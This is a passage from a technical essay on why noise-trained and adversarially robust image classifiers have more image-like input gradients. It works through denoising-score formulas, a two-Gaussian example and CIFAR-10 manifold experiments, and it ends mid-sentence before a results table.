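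Sharper maps can also be worse in other respects. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared the plain gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 1,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, raising a sparsity index from 0.49 to 0.68. But it also raised a measure of how much the map changes relative to the network's logits from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. The same trade-off appeared on pictures of clothing and, more weakly, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

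Bhusal and colleagues then blurred the feature maps inside the adversarially trained networks. This recovered part of the lost stability on the clothing pictures but almost none on CIFAR-10. The 65 participants in a user study rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but these ratings reflect the maps' appearance and don't test what the network uses. The blur acts across neighbouring positions in a picture, unlike averaging over noise, and the experiments included no noise-trained network. Still, the results show that training alone can change how a map looks without improving it on every measure.

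### Why one noisy copy is not the same as no averaging

The 2019 study offers weak evidence that averaging over noise matters less than training on it. With a single noisy copy per step, each step follows the base network's own gradient at one noisy image, yet the repainted images looked only slightly less developed than with 20 or more copies.

But Kaur and colleagues drew new noise at each of the 300 steps, so the errors can partly cancel. Suppose that each single-copy gradient points 84 degrees away from the averaged gradient, that the errors are independent, and that the averaged gradient keeps its direction throughout. After 300 steps of length 0.7, the image has moved 21 units along the averaged gradient and about 12 units in random directions, so the total change points only 30 degrees away from the averaged gradient. A search with N = 1 can therefore average over noise along its path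 almost as well as a search that averages at every step.

A cleaner test would draw one noise vector at the start and keep it for the whole search, so that the effects of different draws can't cancel. Leaving out the noise would also remove the averaging, but a poor result could then mean that the network needs noisy inputs rather than an averaged gradient. A base network trained only at σ = 0.5 is almost never given a clean photograph during training, because the length of the noise vector hardly varies.

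Gradients computed without averaging give better evidence that training on noise contributes to alignment. The maps of Smilkov and colleagues are one example. Srinivas and colleagues also found aligned gradients in noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and they describe no averaging. Noise training can thus produce gradients that look aligned at a given image, though following them would not necessarily turn that image into, say, a recognizable bird.

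### Random perturbations and human observers

Feather and colleagues ran a control experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. They made metamers, images that match a network's activations on a natural image, from adversarially trained networks and from networks of the same architecture trained on random perturbations of equal size. Twenty people per experiment then categorised the metamers. Adversarial training made metamers from the later layers more recognisable. Training on random perturbations did not have the same benefit, and people recognised last-layer metamers from one AlexNet trained this way no better than chance.

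The random perturbations did not help, but this is weak evidence that noise training is not enough to align every network with human vision, because the perturbations were tiny. One of the sizes was an ℓ2 length of 3, which changes each value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.008, or two grey levels. A noise vector at σ = 0.5 is about 65 times as long.

Matching the lengths also puts random noise at a disadvantage. An adversarial perturbation of length 3 can point entirely in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. A random vector of the same length has a typical component of only 0.008 in any one direction, so training on it should change the network little. At σ = 0.5 the typical component is 0.5, still smaller than 3 but no longer negligible. The experiment shows that very weak noise in training is a poor substitute for adversarial training, but it doesn't show what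 strong noise does.

The metamer test follows gradients with respect to the pixels for 24,000 steps to match a whole layer's activations, so it also doesn't measure the input gradient of a class score. None of these networks averaged over noise at prediction time either.

In the same study, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels while making the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did, so smoothing the images does not fully substitute for training the network differently. The study also compared two AlexNet variants that were about equally robust. One had extra filtering to reduce aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too coarsely. The other had fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex, with noise added to their responses during training. People recognised the first network's metamers much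 more often. Because the networks also differed in their filters, this is weak evidence about noise, but it is another case in which noise during training did not guarantee recognisable images.

### The missing combinations

The ordinary network in the 2019 comparison, which Kaur and colleagues label σ = 0, had neither noise training nor averaging. Kaur and colleagues therefore compare generated images for two of the four possible combinations of noise training and averaging, while Smilkov and colleagues compare gradient maps for all four.

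| Base network | Averaging | Gradient maps | Images made by following the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Grainy (Smilkov and colleagues) | Grainy (Kaur and colleagues) |
| Ordinary | Yes | Cleaner, best at σ of 0.1 to 0.2 (Smilkov and colleagues) | No published result found at σ = 0.5 |
| Noise-trained | No | Cleaner (Smilkov and colleagues); aligned on CIFAR-10 (Srinivas and colleagues) | No published result found; N = 1 comes closest |
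| Noise-trained | Yes | Most coherent of the four (Smilkov and colleagues) | Coherent class features (Kaur and colleagues) |

The evidence suggests that training on noise mattered more than averaging over noise for the 2019 images. Noise training improves gradients even without averaging, and averaging gradients over heavily noisy images should help little if the network was never trained on heavy noise. The second reason is only an expectation, though. Averaging an ordinary ResNet-50's gradients at σ = 0.5 might still produce fur, in which case noise training would not be necessary for the effect.

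Filling both missing cells would take little work, because the networks already exist. A fuller experiment would also vary the two noise levels separately, for example by averaging at σ = 0.25 over a network trained at σ = 1.0. This would show which level produces the single, coherent objects that Kaur and colleagues saw at high σ.

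## Why training on noise can make gradients look like images

Training on heavy noise pushes a network to rely on large shapes, which stay legible because noise of σ = 0.5 averages out to about 0.016 over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. This might be why the network's gradients look like parts of objects. For an ideal network, probability theory shows that the gradient is the difference between two reconstructions of the clean image, one that uses knowledge of the class and one that doesn't. This result requires noise training but no averaging at prediction time. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and Kaur and colleagues followed a slightly different gradient in 2019.

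### The score of the data

Let p(x) be the probability density of images. The score of the data is ∇log p(x), the gradient of the log density with respect to the pixels. It points in the direction that increases an image's probability density fastest. It is unrelated to a class score because it depends only on the images, not on any network. The images of a single class y have their own score, ∇log p(x|y).

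Clean photographs probably occupy such a thin part of the space of pixel values that p(x) is zero almost everywhere, where its logarithm is undefined. Noise removes this problem. If u = x + ε is a noisy image, its density is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each clean image:

p_σ(u) = E_x[φ_σ(u − x)].

This blurred density is smooth and positive everywhere. Differentiating the bumps gives

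∇p_σ(u) = E_x[((x − u)/σ²) φ_σ(u − x)].

Dividing by p_σ(u) weights each clean image by the probability that u came from it. The weighted average of the clean images is E[x | u], so

∇log p_σ(u) = (E[x | u] − u)/σ².

E[x | u] has the lowest mean squared error of any estimate of the clean image, so it is the best possible denoiser by that measure. The score therefore points from each noisy image towards its denoised version. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) attributes the formula to Tweedie and Miyasawa. Diffusion models use it to generate images.

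### A difference of two denoised images

Noise training gives the network a noisy image u and asks for the class. Many clean images of different classes could have produced the same u, so the average loss at u is

−Σ_y P(y | u) log f_y(u).

This is lowest when f_y(u) = P(y | u). With unlimited data and capacity, noise training therefore makes the base network output the true probability of each class given the noisy image.

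By Bayes' rule, P(y | u) = p_σ(u | y) P(y) / p_σ(u). Taking logarithms and differentiating removes P(y), which doesn't depend on the image:

∇log P(y | u) = ∇log p_σ(u | y) − ∇log p_σ(u).

The gradient is the score of the class's images minus the score of all images. Each score is a denoised image minus u, divided by σ², so u cancels:

∇log P(y | u) = (E[x | u, y] − E[x | u])/σ².

Thiry and Guth give this formula and describe the gradient as the details that a denoiser recovers when given the class. Suppose u is a noisy photograph of a cat and y is "terrier". Without the class, the denoiser returns something close to the cat. With the class "terrier", it returns its best estimate of a terrier that could have produced the same noisy image. The gradient adds the terrier's features and removes the cat's.

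The pixel-shuffling argument against the Lipschitz bound doesn't apply here. A classifier that scrambles pixels would misclassify noisy versions of real photographs, so it is not the optimum of noise training on those photographs.

Anything in the picture that is independent of the class cancels, because both reconstructions contain it. Srinivas and colleagues prove a related theorem that the best possible classifier's gradient is confined to the parts of the image that carry information about the class, such as the bird and not the branch behind it. They add that a dataset with many diverse classes may have no uninformative background, since even the background can hint at the class. They acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training should bring real networks close to this ideal.

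The formula also suggests why the noise level changed the pictures in 2019. At low σ, most of the noisy image is still legible, so knowing the class can change only small details of the reconstruction. At higher σ, the layout is uncertain, and knowing the class can change the reconstruction of a whole animal. This matches the scattered features that Kaur and colleagues saw at σ = 0.25 and the single, coherent objects they saw at σ = 1.0. At very high σ, the noisy image gives almost no information about the original, and the gradient approaches the average image of the class minus the average of all images, which for most classes would be a featureless blur.

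The difference between the two reconstructions can be tiny. Thiry and Guth trained one network to classify and denoise, and applied it to a CIFAR-10 image with noise of σ ≈ 0.2. The images it produced with and without the class looked nearly identical, and the researchers magnified the difference 500 times to display it. They concluded that the class told the denoiser little in this case. A small difference is what the formula predicts whenever the classifier already recognises the class it is given, because

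E[x | u] = Σ_c P(c | u) E[x | u, c],

and the two reconstructions coincide once P(y | u) reaches 1. A search with steps of fixed length can still follow a tiny gradient. But small errors in a network could easily swamp it.

### Two Gaussian classes

A two-dimensional example shows how training on noise changes what a classifier relies on. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05), and both have covariance diag(1, 0.0004). The centres are 2 apart in the first coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1, and only 0.1 apart in the second, where it is 0.02. Despite the smaller gap, the second coordinate is more reliable. Used alone, it identifies the class 99.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first.

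For two Gaussian classes with centres ±μ and a shared covariance C, the log-odds log(f₊/f₋) of the best classifier are 2μᵀC⁻¹x, and their gradient is 2C⁻¹μ. Each coordinate's weight is its class difference divided by its variance. Without noise, the gradient is proportional to

(1/1, 0.05/0.0004) = (1, 125),

so it points almost entirely along the faint coordinate.

Noise of σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances. This barely affects the first coordinate, whose variance rises from 1 to 1.25, but it multiplies the second's variance by 626. The gradient becomes proportional to

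(1/1.25, 0.05/0.2504) ≈ (0.8, 0.2).

The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class centres falls from 87 to 11 degrees. The denoising formula gives the same answer. Changing the class from "−" to "+" moves the denoised point by (0.4, 0.1). Dividing this by σ² = 0.25 gives (1.6, 0.4), which is twice (0.8, 0.2).

If the coordinates were patterns in an image, a person would see only the first. Following the ordinary classifier's gradient would add the invisible pattern, while following the noise-trained classifier's gradient would mostly add the visible one. Averaging at prediction time could not have caused this change, because both classifiers' log-odds are linear and averaging leaves their gradients unchanged.

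Training on noise also makes the classifier more robust, increasing the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary from 0.058 to 0.98. Accuracy falls from 99.6% to 84% on clean points but rises from 55% to 82% on noisy ones.

Noise training suppresses directions in which the data vary less than the noise, whether or not those directions are meaningful, so the example doesn't prove that noise training favours what people see. In photographs, fine patterns vary much less than broad ones, so the training may suppress a cat's whiskers along with patterns that look like static.

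### A theorem about the amount of noise

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, by Pang, Lin and colleagues, looks at noise training from a different angle. Its Theorem 5 asks how the training loss of a fixed network changes as the noise increases. Let v be the variance of the noise (the paper writes σ for this variance), and let R(v) = E[−log f_y(x + ε)] be the noise-training loss. Then

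dR/dv = ½ E[∇log f_y(u) · ∇log p_v(u | y)],

where p_v(u | y) is the density of class y's images after blurring with noise of variance v. For a small amount of noise, the loss is therefore approximately

R(0) + (v/2) E[∇log f_y(x) · ∇log p(x | y)].

The first term is the ordinary loss. Pang and colleagues interpret the second as a gradient-alignment term and connect it to the 2019 pictures.

The sign is a problem for this interpretation. Training lowers the loss, and the inner product is lowest when the two vectors point in opposite directions. As the paper states, the term favours a gradient that matches −∇log p(x|y). Following such a gradient would make the image less typical of the class. On its own, the term also has no minimum, because once the inner product is negative, making the gradient ten times as long makes it ten times as negative.

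Score matching, a standard way to fit a model's score to that of the data, shows what a true alignment term looks like. It minimises

½ E‖s(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²,

where s is the model's score. Expanding the square gives the inner product a minus sign, which rewards agreement, and adds the term ½‖s‖², which keeps the model's score from growing without limit. Theorem 5 has the opposite sign and no squared term.

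Integration by parts gives the theorem a more useful reading. It moves the derivative from the density onto the network:

dR/dv = ½ E[Δ(−log f_y(u))].

Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values. Noise raises the average loss where the loss curves upwards, so noise training penalises curvature. Where the logits are linear, as they are within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the Laplacian of the loss is

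Σ_c f_c ‖∇log f_c‖²,

the squared length of the log-probability gradients, averaged over the classes with the network's own probabilities as weights. The kinks between pieces contribute further terms. Apart from the kinks, the penalty depends on the length of the gradients and not on whether they agree with the score of the data.

The two Gaussian classes confirm this. On clean points, the expected inner product in Theorem 5 is about 170 for the ordinary classifier and 0.36 for the noise-trained one. Noise training shrinks the product but leaves it positive, so the gradient does not turn to match −∇log p(x|y). The direction changes because the penalty competes with the ordinary loss. A classifier that must keep its gradient short gets the most class separation from directions in which the classes lie far apart, and the faint coordinate is useful only with a very long gradient.

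Pang and colleagues write, "We would not say that our explanations are conclusive." In an appendix, they point out that perfect alignment is impossible. The class probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients must sum to zero, whereas the gradients of the class densities add up to the gradient of the overall density. The blurred-posterior formula avoids this conflict because it subtracts the score of all images.

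The same appendix shows how to reverse the sign of the alignment term by training on γR(0) − R(v) with γ above 1. But this objective falls as the loss on noisy images rises, so a network could lower it without limit by classifying clean images well and making ever more confident mistakes on noisy ones.

### Good predictions with bad gradients

The blurred-posterior account assumes that the network has learned the posterior exactly. A network that comes close can still have a very different gradient, because a small ripple in a function can have a steep slope. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves this for almost any classification problem in which the class is sometimes uncertain. The proof multiplies the true probability by 1 + sin(nx₁)/n, where x₁ is one coordinate of the input. As n grows, the ripple's height shrinks to zero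 but its slope stays about as steep.

In their 50-dimensional test, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the excess cross-entropy, the part of the loss due to wrong probabilities, from about 0.002 to 0.0000002. The gradient's mean squared error stayed at about 0.34. By direct calculation, the true gradient's mean squared length is about 0.18, so the classifier's probabilities were nearly perfect but its gradient was mostly wrong. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the predictions still improved as n grew, while the gradient's error rose from about 4 to about 300.

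Sahu and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the classifier's log probability has first and second derivatives no larger than those of the true posterior typically are, an excess cross-entropy of ε² limits the gradient's mean squared error to roughly

dε / (σ² P(y)),

up to constants and logarithms, where d is again the number of pixel values. The true posterior meets these conditions because of the noise. Its gradient is a difference of two denoised images divided by σ², so it can't be longer than the largest distance between two clean images divided by σ².

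This guarantee is far from covering the 2019 network. Halving the gradient's typical error requires a 16-fold reduction in excess cross-entropy, and Sahu and colleagues prove that no better rate is possible under their conditions. The theorem also requires ε to be at most P(y)/√2, so for one of 1,000 equally common classes, the excess cross-entropy would have to be below 0.0000005, which no ImageNet classifier is likely to reach. Sahu and colleagues also note that some of the smoothness conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

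Averaging at prediction time partly addresses this problem. By Stein's lemma, the gradient of an averaged probability depends only on the network's outputs, so ripples in the base network do little harm. If those outputs differ from the true posterior by η (in root mean square) over the noisy copies of an image, the distance between the two averaged gradients is at most η/σ. At σ = 0.5, an excess cross-entropy of 0.0000002 limits the typical gradient error to about 0.0006, whatever the network's smoothness or the number of pixels. But this limit is absolute, and the gradient itself can be small. At the start of a targeted search, when the class has a probability of 0.001, the gradient is at most 0.0067 long, so a network with a larger, more realistic excess cross-entropy could still get its direction wrong.

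Some indirect evidence suggests that real noise-trained classifiers differ from denoisers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained a classifier on noisy images, with the same architecture as a diffusion model's encoder, and then trained adversarially robust classifiers to match the internal features of either this network or the diffusion model. Matching the diffusion model's features made the robust classifier's input gradient smaller, especially for broad patterns. Matching the noise-trained classifier's features reduced robustness and made the gradient more sensitive to medium and fine detail, the opposite of what the two-Gaussian example suggests. This is a reason for caution rather than a refutation, because the gradient was measured in the robust classifiers, not in the noise-trained classifier itself.

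### Gradients at clean images

The denoising formula describes the gradient at noisy images. The blurred posterior is also defined at a clean photograph, but nothing in training makes the network learn it there. A clean image has noise of length zero, which at σ = 0.5 is about 550 standard deviations below the typical noise length in training.

The network's behaviour on clean images therefore depends on how it extrapolates. It may extrapolate well, since noise-trained classifiers often recognise clean photographs, but it could label an image correctly and still have the wrong gradient there. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* found uninformative gradients in the opposite case, when classifiers trained without noise received noisy images.

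Kaur and colleagues avoided most of this problem by computing every gradient at noisy copies of the image. Noisy copies of the original photograph were the kind of input the base network had seen in training. Adding noise at prediction time has this benefit even with a single copy per step, when hardly any averaging takes place within the step. Later in the search, the copies are less certain to resemble the training inputs, because the noise is added to a partly repainted photograph.

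Training on many noise levels would also cover nearly clean images. Thiry and Guth do this, with classification noise ranging from 1 to 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. But their formula for the gradient divides the difference between the denoised images by σ², so a slight error in that difference becomes a large error in the gradient as σ approaches zero. They link this instability to the weakness of classifiers that add noise only during training.

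### The freedom in a single logit

The account has a further gap that better training would not close. It describes the gradient of a log probability, while the 2019 search followed the gradient of a single logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit,

z̃_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x),

leaves all the probabilities unchanged, along with the loss and the certified radii. But it changes the gradient of every logit by ∇g(x), which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that an individual logit's gradient is meaningless on its own and may tell us nothing about how the network classifies.

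*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. The modified network gives the same probabilities as the original, and heatmaps computed from those probabilities don't change, but heatmaps computed from its logits highlight the upper left corner of the picture, whatever the class. These maps come from the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the same argument applies to input gradients.

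The 2019 experiment has the same weakness. If g were a steep linear function whose gradient looks like static, every repainted photograph would fill with that static, even though the smoothed classifier's predictions would stay the same. Averaging over noise wouldn't help, because it leaves the gradient of a linear function unchanged. The log-odds between two classes and the cross-entropy loss don't depend on g, because it cancels. The blurred-posterior account therefore applies most directly to the cross-entropy loss, which gave Kaur and colleagues less convincing pictures than their other method.

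### What might fix the shared function

To explain what determines g in ordinary training, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of the images themselves. If exp(z_y(x)) is proportional to the joint density of the image and the class, the softmax still gives the correct class probabilities, and the gradient of the logit is the score of the class's images, ∇log p(x|y). Raising a logit would then lead to the most typical images of the class, which is roughly what the 2019 search seemed to do.

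Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether bringing a classifier's implicit model closer to the data makes its gradients look better. They added a score-matching term to the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Bringing the implicit model closer to the data made the gradients more structured and more informative about the network, and pushing it away did the reverse. The main score-matched network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. The experiment shows that a good implicit model can produce structured gradients, but not that noise training produces a good implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that ordinary training does so by accident.

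Noise training gives no direct incentive to learn such a model. A density of clean images should fall sharply when noise is added, because noisy images are improbable. Srinivas and Fleuret's version of score matching pushes logits down on noisy copies relative to the clean image, whereas noise training only requires the correct logit to stay above the others. A network can do both by lowering all its logits together, but this doesn't reduce the cross-entropy loss.

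A more mundane reply comes from the way networks learn. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit c is f_c − 1 for the correct class and f_c for the others, and these add up to zero. In a ResNet-50, each logit is a weighted sum of the same final features, with one row of weights per class. Each training step therefore changes the rows in ways that cancel when added, and the average row keeps its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, random rows largely cancel from the beginning, leaving an average about 1/32 as long as a typical row. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The average logit should then vary little from image to image, so that approximately

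z_t = log f_t − (1/k) Σ_c log f_c,

where t is the target class and k is the number of classes.

Under the blurred-posterior account, the gradient of this logit is

(E[x | u, t] − (1/k) Σ_c E[x | u, c])/σ².

The logit gradient is again a difference of denoised images, the reconstruction for the target class minus the average reconstruction over all 1,000 classes. Unlike the log-probability gradient, this difference doesn't vanish once the network recognises the target, so the logit can keep rising after the probability has levelled off.

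The weakness of this reply is that it needs accurate log probabilities for every class, including implausible ones. Raising an implausible class's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ adds only about a millionth to the loss but changes the log probability by 6.9, so cross-entropy leaves most of the terms in the average poorly determined. Repeating the 2019 search with the average logit subtracted from the target logit would test the single-logit objection directly, because the subtraction cancels g. If the pictures stayed the same, the objection would not matter for that network.

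## Measuring alignment in noise-trained networks

The denoising formula predicts that an ideal noise-trained network has gradients made of image content. Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely real networks match this ideal by comparing the input gradients of CIFAR-10 networks with the output of a diffusion model. They use "randomized smoothing" to mean training with noise, without averaging over noise, so they did not measure a smoothed classifier.

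### Changes that stay among natural images

Almost any random change to a photograph's pixels adds static. Only a few kinds of change, such as a dog turning its head or the light dimming, produce another natural image. Srinivas and colleagues model natural images as a manifold, a curved surface of k dimensions inside the d-dimensional space of pixel values, with k much smaller than d. At any image x, the directions along this surface form a flat tangent space. Every change u to x is the sum of an on-manifold part, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part u_off, which is perpendicular to it.

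Their hypothesis is that robust networks respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and that this makes their gradients look like image content. To make it precise, let f be a class score and u Gaussian noise with standard deviation s per pixel value. This noise only probes the network and has nothing to do with the noise in training. The network is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

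E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

Their theorem states that, as s shrinks to zero, the left-hand side becomes the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

In the proof, tiny noise u changes the score by ∇f(x)·u. The entries of u are independent with variance s², so the mean square of this change is s²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of u has the same variance in every off-manifold direction and none in the tangent space, so the change it causes has mean square s²‖∇f_off‖². Dividing the second mean square by the first cancels s² and leaves ‖∇f_off‖²/‖∇f‖².

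The theorem holds wherever f has a nonzero gradient, so it applies to a smoothed classifier as well as to a base network. But it is close to a restatement, because when the noise is tiny, being insensitive to a direction is the same as having a small gradient component along it. With larger noise the two can differ, because the manifold curves away from its tangent space and a ReLU network's gradient changes from one linear piece to the next. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the link to hold with larger noise, but they do not prove it.

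### Why training might flatten some directions first

Noise training and adversarial training treat all directions alike, so the hypothesis needs an explanation for why robust training should make networks less sensitive in off-manifold directions in particular.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that when training penalizes the squared length of the gradient, the rest of the loss determines which part of the gradient shrinks first. The squared length is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to tell apart, because the classes differ along the manifold, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not, because no training images lie off the manifold. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first, and accuracy should suffer once the penalty is strong enough to reduce on-manifold sensitivity too.

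The argument is exact for linear models. Weight decay makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training images, so if those images lie in a linear subspace, the gradient does too. Noise training with a squared loss has the same effect.

The same shift occurs with the two Gaussian classes from the discussion of noise training. If the first coordinate represents the manifold and the faint second coordinate represents the directions off it, training with σ = 0.5 cuts the off-manifold share of the squared gradient from 99.99% to about 6%.

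### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs, with ten random seeds. One series used noise training with increasing σ. Others used a gradient penalty, adversarial training with ℓ2-bounded PGD, or a smoothness penalty on the squared difference between the outputs at x and x + ε.

To find the tangent space, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 128 numbers, and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to an image's code move the reconstruction along 128 directions in pixel space. The researchers projected random noise onto either these directions or the remaining 2,944, and measured how much the classifier's output changed for a perturbation of fixed length.

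They measured alignment with LPIPS, which passes two images through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares its internal activations. One image was the input gradient. The other was an estimate of the score of the data at σ = 0.5, computed by subtracting the original image from a diffusion model's denoised version and dividing by σ². (If this σ refers to pixels scaled from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models, it equals 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.) LPIPS is a distance, so they plotted 1 − LPIPS, which is higher for more similar images.

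### A rise, a peak and a fall

With little or no training noise, the networks responded more strongly to off-manifold than to on-manifold perturbations. Increasing the training noise steadily lowered the off-manifold response while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. At high noise levels, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it, as expected from the training-loss argument. The similarity between the gradient and the score rose gradually, peaked at an intermediate noise level, and then declined.

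Srinivas and colleagues name three regimes. Networks with "weak robustness" are accurate, but their gradients look like noise. Networks with "Bayes-aligned robustness" are still accurate, are less sensitive to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it, and have the gradients most similar to the score. The name refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities. Networks with "excessive robustness" do not respond even to changes that turn one class into another, and they lose both accuracy and alignment.

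This seems to conflict with the 2019 pictures, where the least accurate network, trained at σ = 1.0, produced the most coherent objects. Image size may explain the difference. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a 224-by-224 photograph to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and reduces noise of σ = 1.0 to about 0.14. Large shapes in an ImageNet photograph are therefore still visible at noise levels that would obscure a CIFAR-10 image, and the 2019 networks may all have been trained in the range where alignment still increases with noise.

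Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) also found a peak in the middle, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained one architecture with different mixtures of two objectives, classifying images and modelling their distribution. An intermediate mixture agreed best with human vision on all six of their comparisons. They varied the objective rather than the noise level, so this result is only a parallel.

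### Several methods with a common effect

The gradient penalty and PGD gave curves of the same shape as noise training. The curves don't show which method aligns gradients best for a given amount of robustness, because each is plotted against a different quantity (noise level, penalty weight or attack size).

The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because all these methods shorten the gradient when perturbations are small. Ignoring the kinks in a ReLU network, weak training noise acts as a penalty on squared gradient length. The smoothness penalty has much the same effect on the network's outputs. A small adversarial perturbation of length r raises the loss by about r times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training penalises that length too.

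Shortening the gradient can be enough to change its appearance. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an ImageNet transformer on clean images with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. It classified 51.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network. The gradients of both networks followed the edges in the photograph about equally well. But the penalty needed smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 reached 30.0% with them and only 6.8% with ReLUs.

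### How much of the gradient lies on the manifold

"Less sensitive off the manifold than on it" is a weaker condition than it sounds. The tangent space has 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 4.2% of its squared length there. A classifier with such a gradient is equally sensitive, on average, to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length. The two sensitivity curves should therefore cross roughly where the gradient is no better aligned with the tangent space than a random vector, at ρ ≈ 0.96.

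For half of the gradient's squared norm to lie in the tangent space, the on-manifold response would have to be nearly five times the off-manifold response. The crossing shows that noise training moves the gradient towards the manifold, but not that the gradient lies along it. It also shows that an ordinary network's gradient is less aligned with the manifold than a random direction would be.

A gradient can lie entirely within the tangent space and still not show the right class. Dimming the light or shifting the picture by one pixel, for example, keeps an image on the manifold without changing its class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose a narrower signal manifold, which contains only changes that carry information about the class. They tested this on handwritten digits with a letter "A" placed above or below the digit as a distractor. An ordinary network responded less to noise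 on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one showed a much larger difference. The experiment did not include a noise-trained network.

### What the missing average could change

Averaging the gradients over noisy copies might matter most at high training noise, where alignment declined. The network may have lost information about the classes at that noise level. Clean images also look less like the training images as σ grows, so the decline may come partly from gradients at clean images depending more on extrapolation. Averaging over noise at the training level would largely remove this second cause, and the peak in alignment might then move to a higher σ or flatten out.

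Comparing every network with the same score estimate could also produce a peak. According to the denoising formula, an ideal network's gradient depends on the noise level it was trained for, but the diffusion model's score estimate was always taken at σ = 0.5. A network trained with much heavier noise could have the right gradient for its own noise level and still match this estimate poorly.

The curves for gradient penalties and PGD also fall, although those methods add no Gaussian noise to the training images. This suggests that lost class information explains at least part of the decline. The accuracy figures also support this explanation.

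### Limits of the yardstick

Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradients with the score, because the ideal reference, the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, is unknown for photographs. They chose the score as a substitute because both lie along the same manifold. The two vectors still differ, since the score includes the background, which cancels in the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient.

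Comparison with the score estimate may also favor gradients that trace edges of any kind. If the denoiser is given a clean photograph and set to remove noise of σ = 0.5, it smooths away fine detail because there is no noise to remove. Subtracting the photograph then leaves mostly that detail with its sign reversed. A gradient that traces outlines could resemble this image without showing anything about how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the loss gradient was stronger at stronger edges in an adversarially trained transformer and weaker there in an ordinary one, with correlations of +0.57 and −0.44 between gradient strength and edge strength, both on a logarithmic scale. Comparing the score estimate with a plain edge map, made without any classifier, would show how much of the LPIPS similarity edges can account for.

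In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the result with the score of all images, without separating them by class. But the sum of the logits is exactly what the softmax leaves undetermined. Chang Ortega and colleagues read a classifier as a model of images in which an image's density is proportional to Σ_c exp(z_c). The gradient of the log density, Σ_c f_c ∇z_c, is a better-founded choice than the plain sum and weights each logit's gradient by the probability of its class.

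Srinivas and colleagues also ran the comparison with the logit of the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model, and saw no qualitative difference. The rise and fall therefore don't depend on using the summed logits. But this version tests only the gradient of the class the network predicts, whereas the 2019 search followed the gradient of a different class.

LPIPS adds its own uncertainty because its developers designed it to match human judgments of distorted photographs, not gradient maps. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that, unless they are enlarged first, the outputs of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers have only one spatial position. Much of the comparison therefore leaves out where things are in the image.

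The researchers chose the noise level of the score estimate so that the resulting reference would look good to people. They did this before running the LPIPS comparisons, so they did not tune the noise level to produce the peak. Repeating the measurement at several noise levels would show whether the peak's position depends on their choice.

### Training for alignment to test robustness

If aligned gradients and robustness go together, training a network for aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a term to the usual loss:

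−log f_y(x) + λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇z_t(x), g(x, t))].

Here g(x, t) is a target gradient for changing image x into class t, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ is the term's weight. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so the term does not directly penalize long gradients.

Ganz and colleagues used four targets. Three point from x to another image: one arbitrary training image per class, the average image of the class, or the nearest image of the class. The fourth is the difference between a diffusion model's score for class t and its score for all images, which is the gradient given by the blurred-posterior formula. They computed it at medium noise levels, where it is large enough to matter and still related to the original image.

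The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 give accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack:

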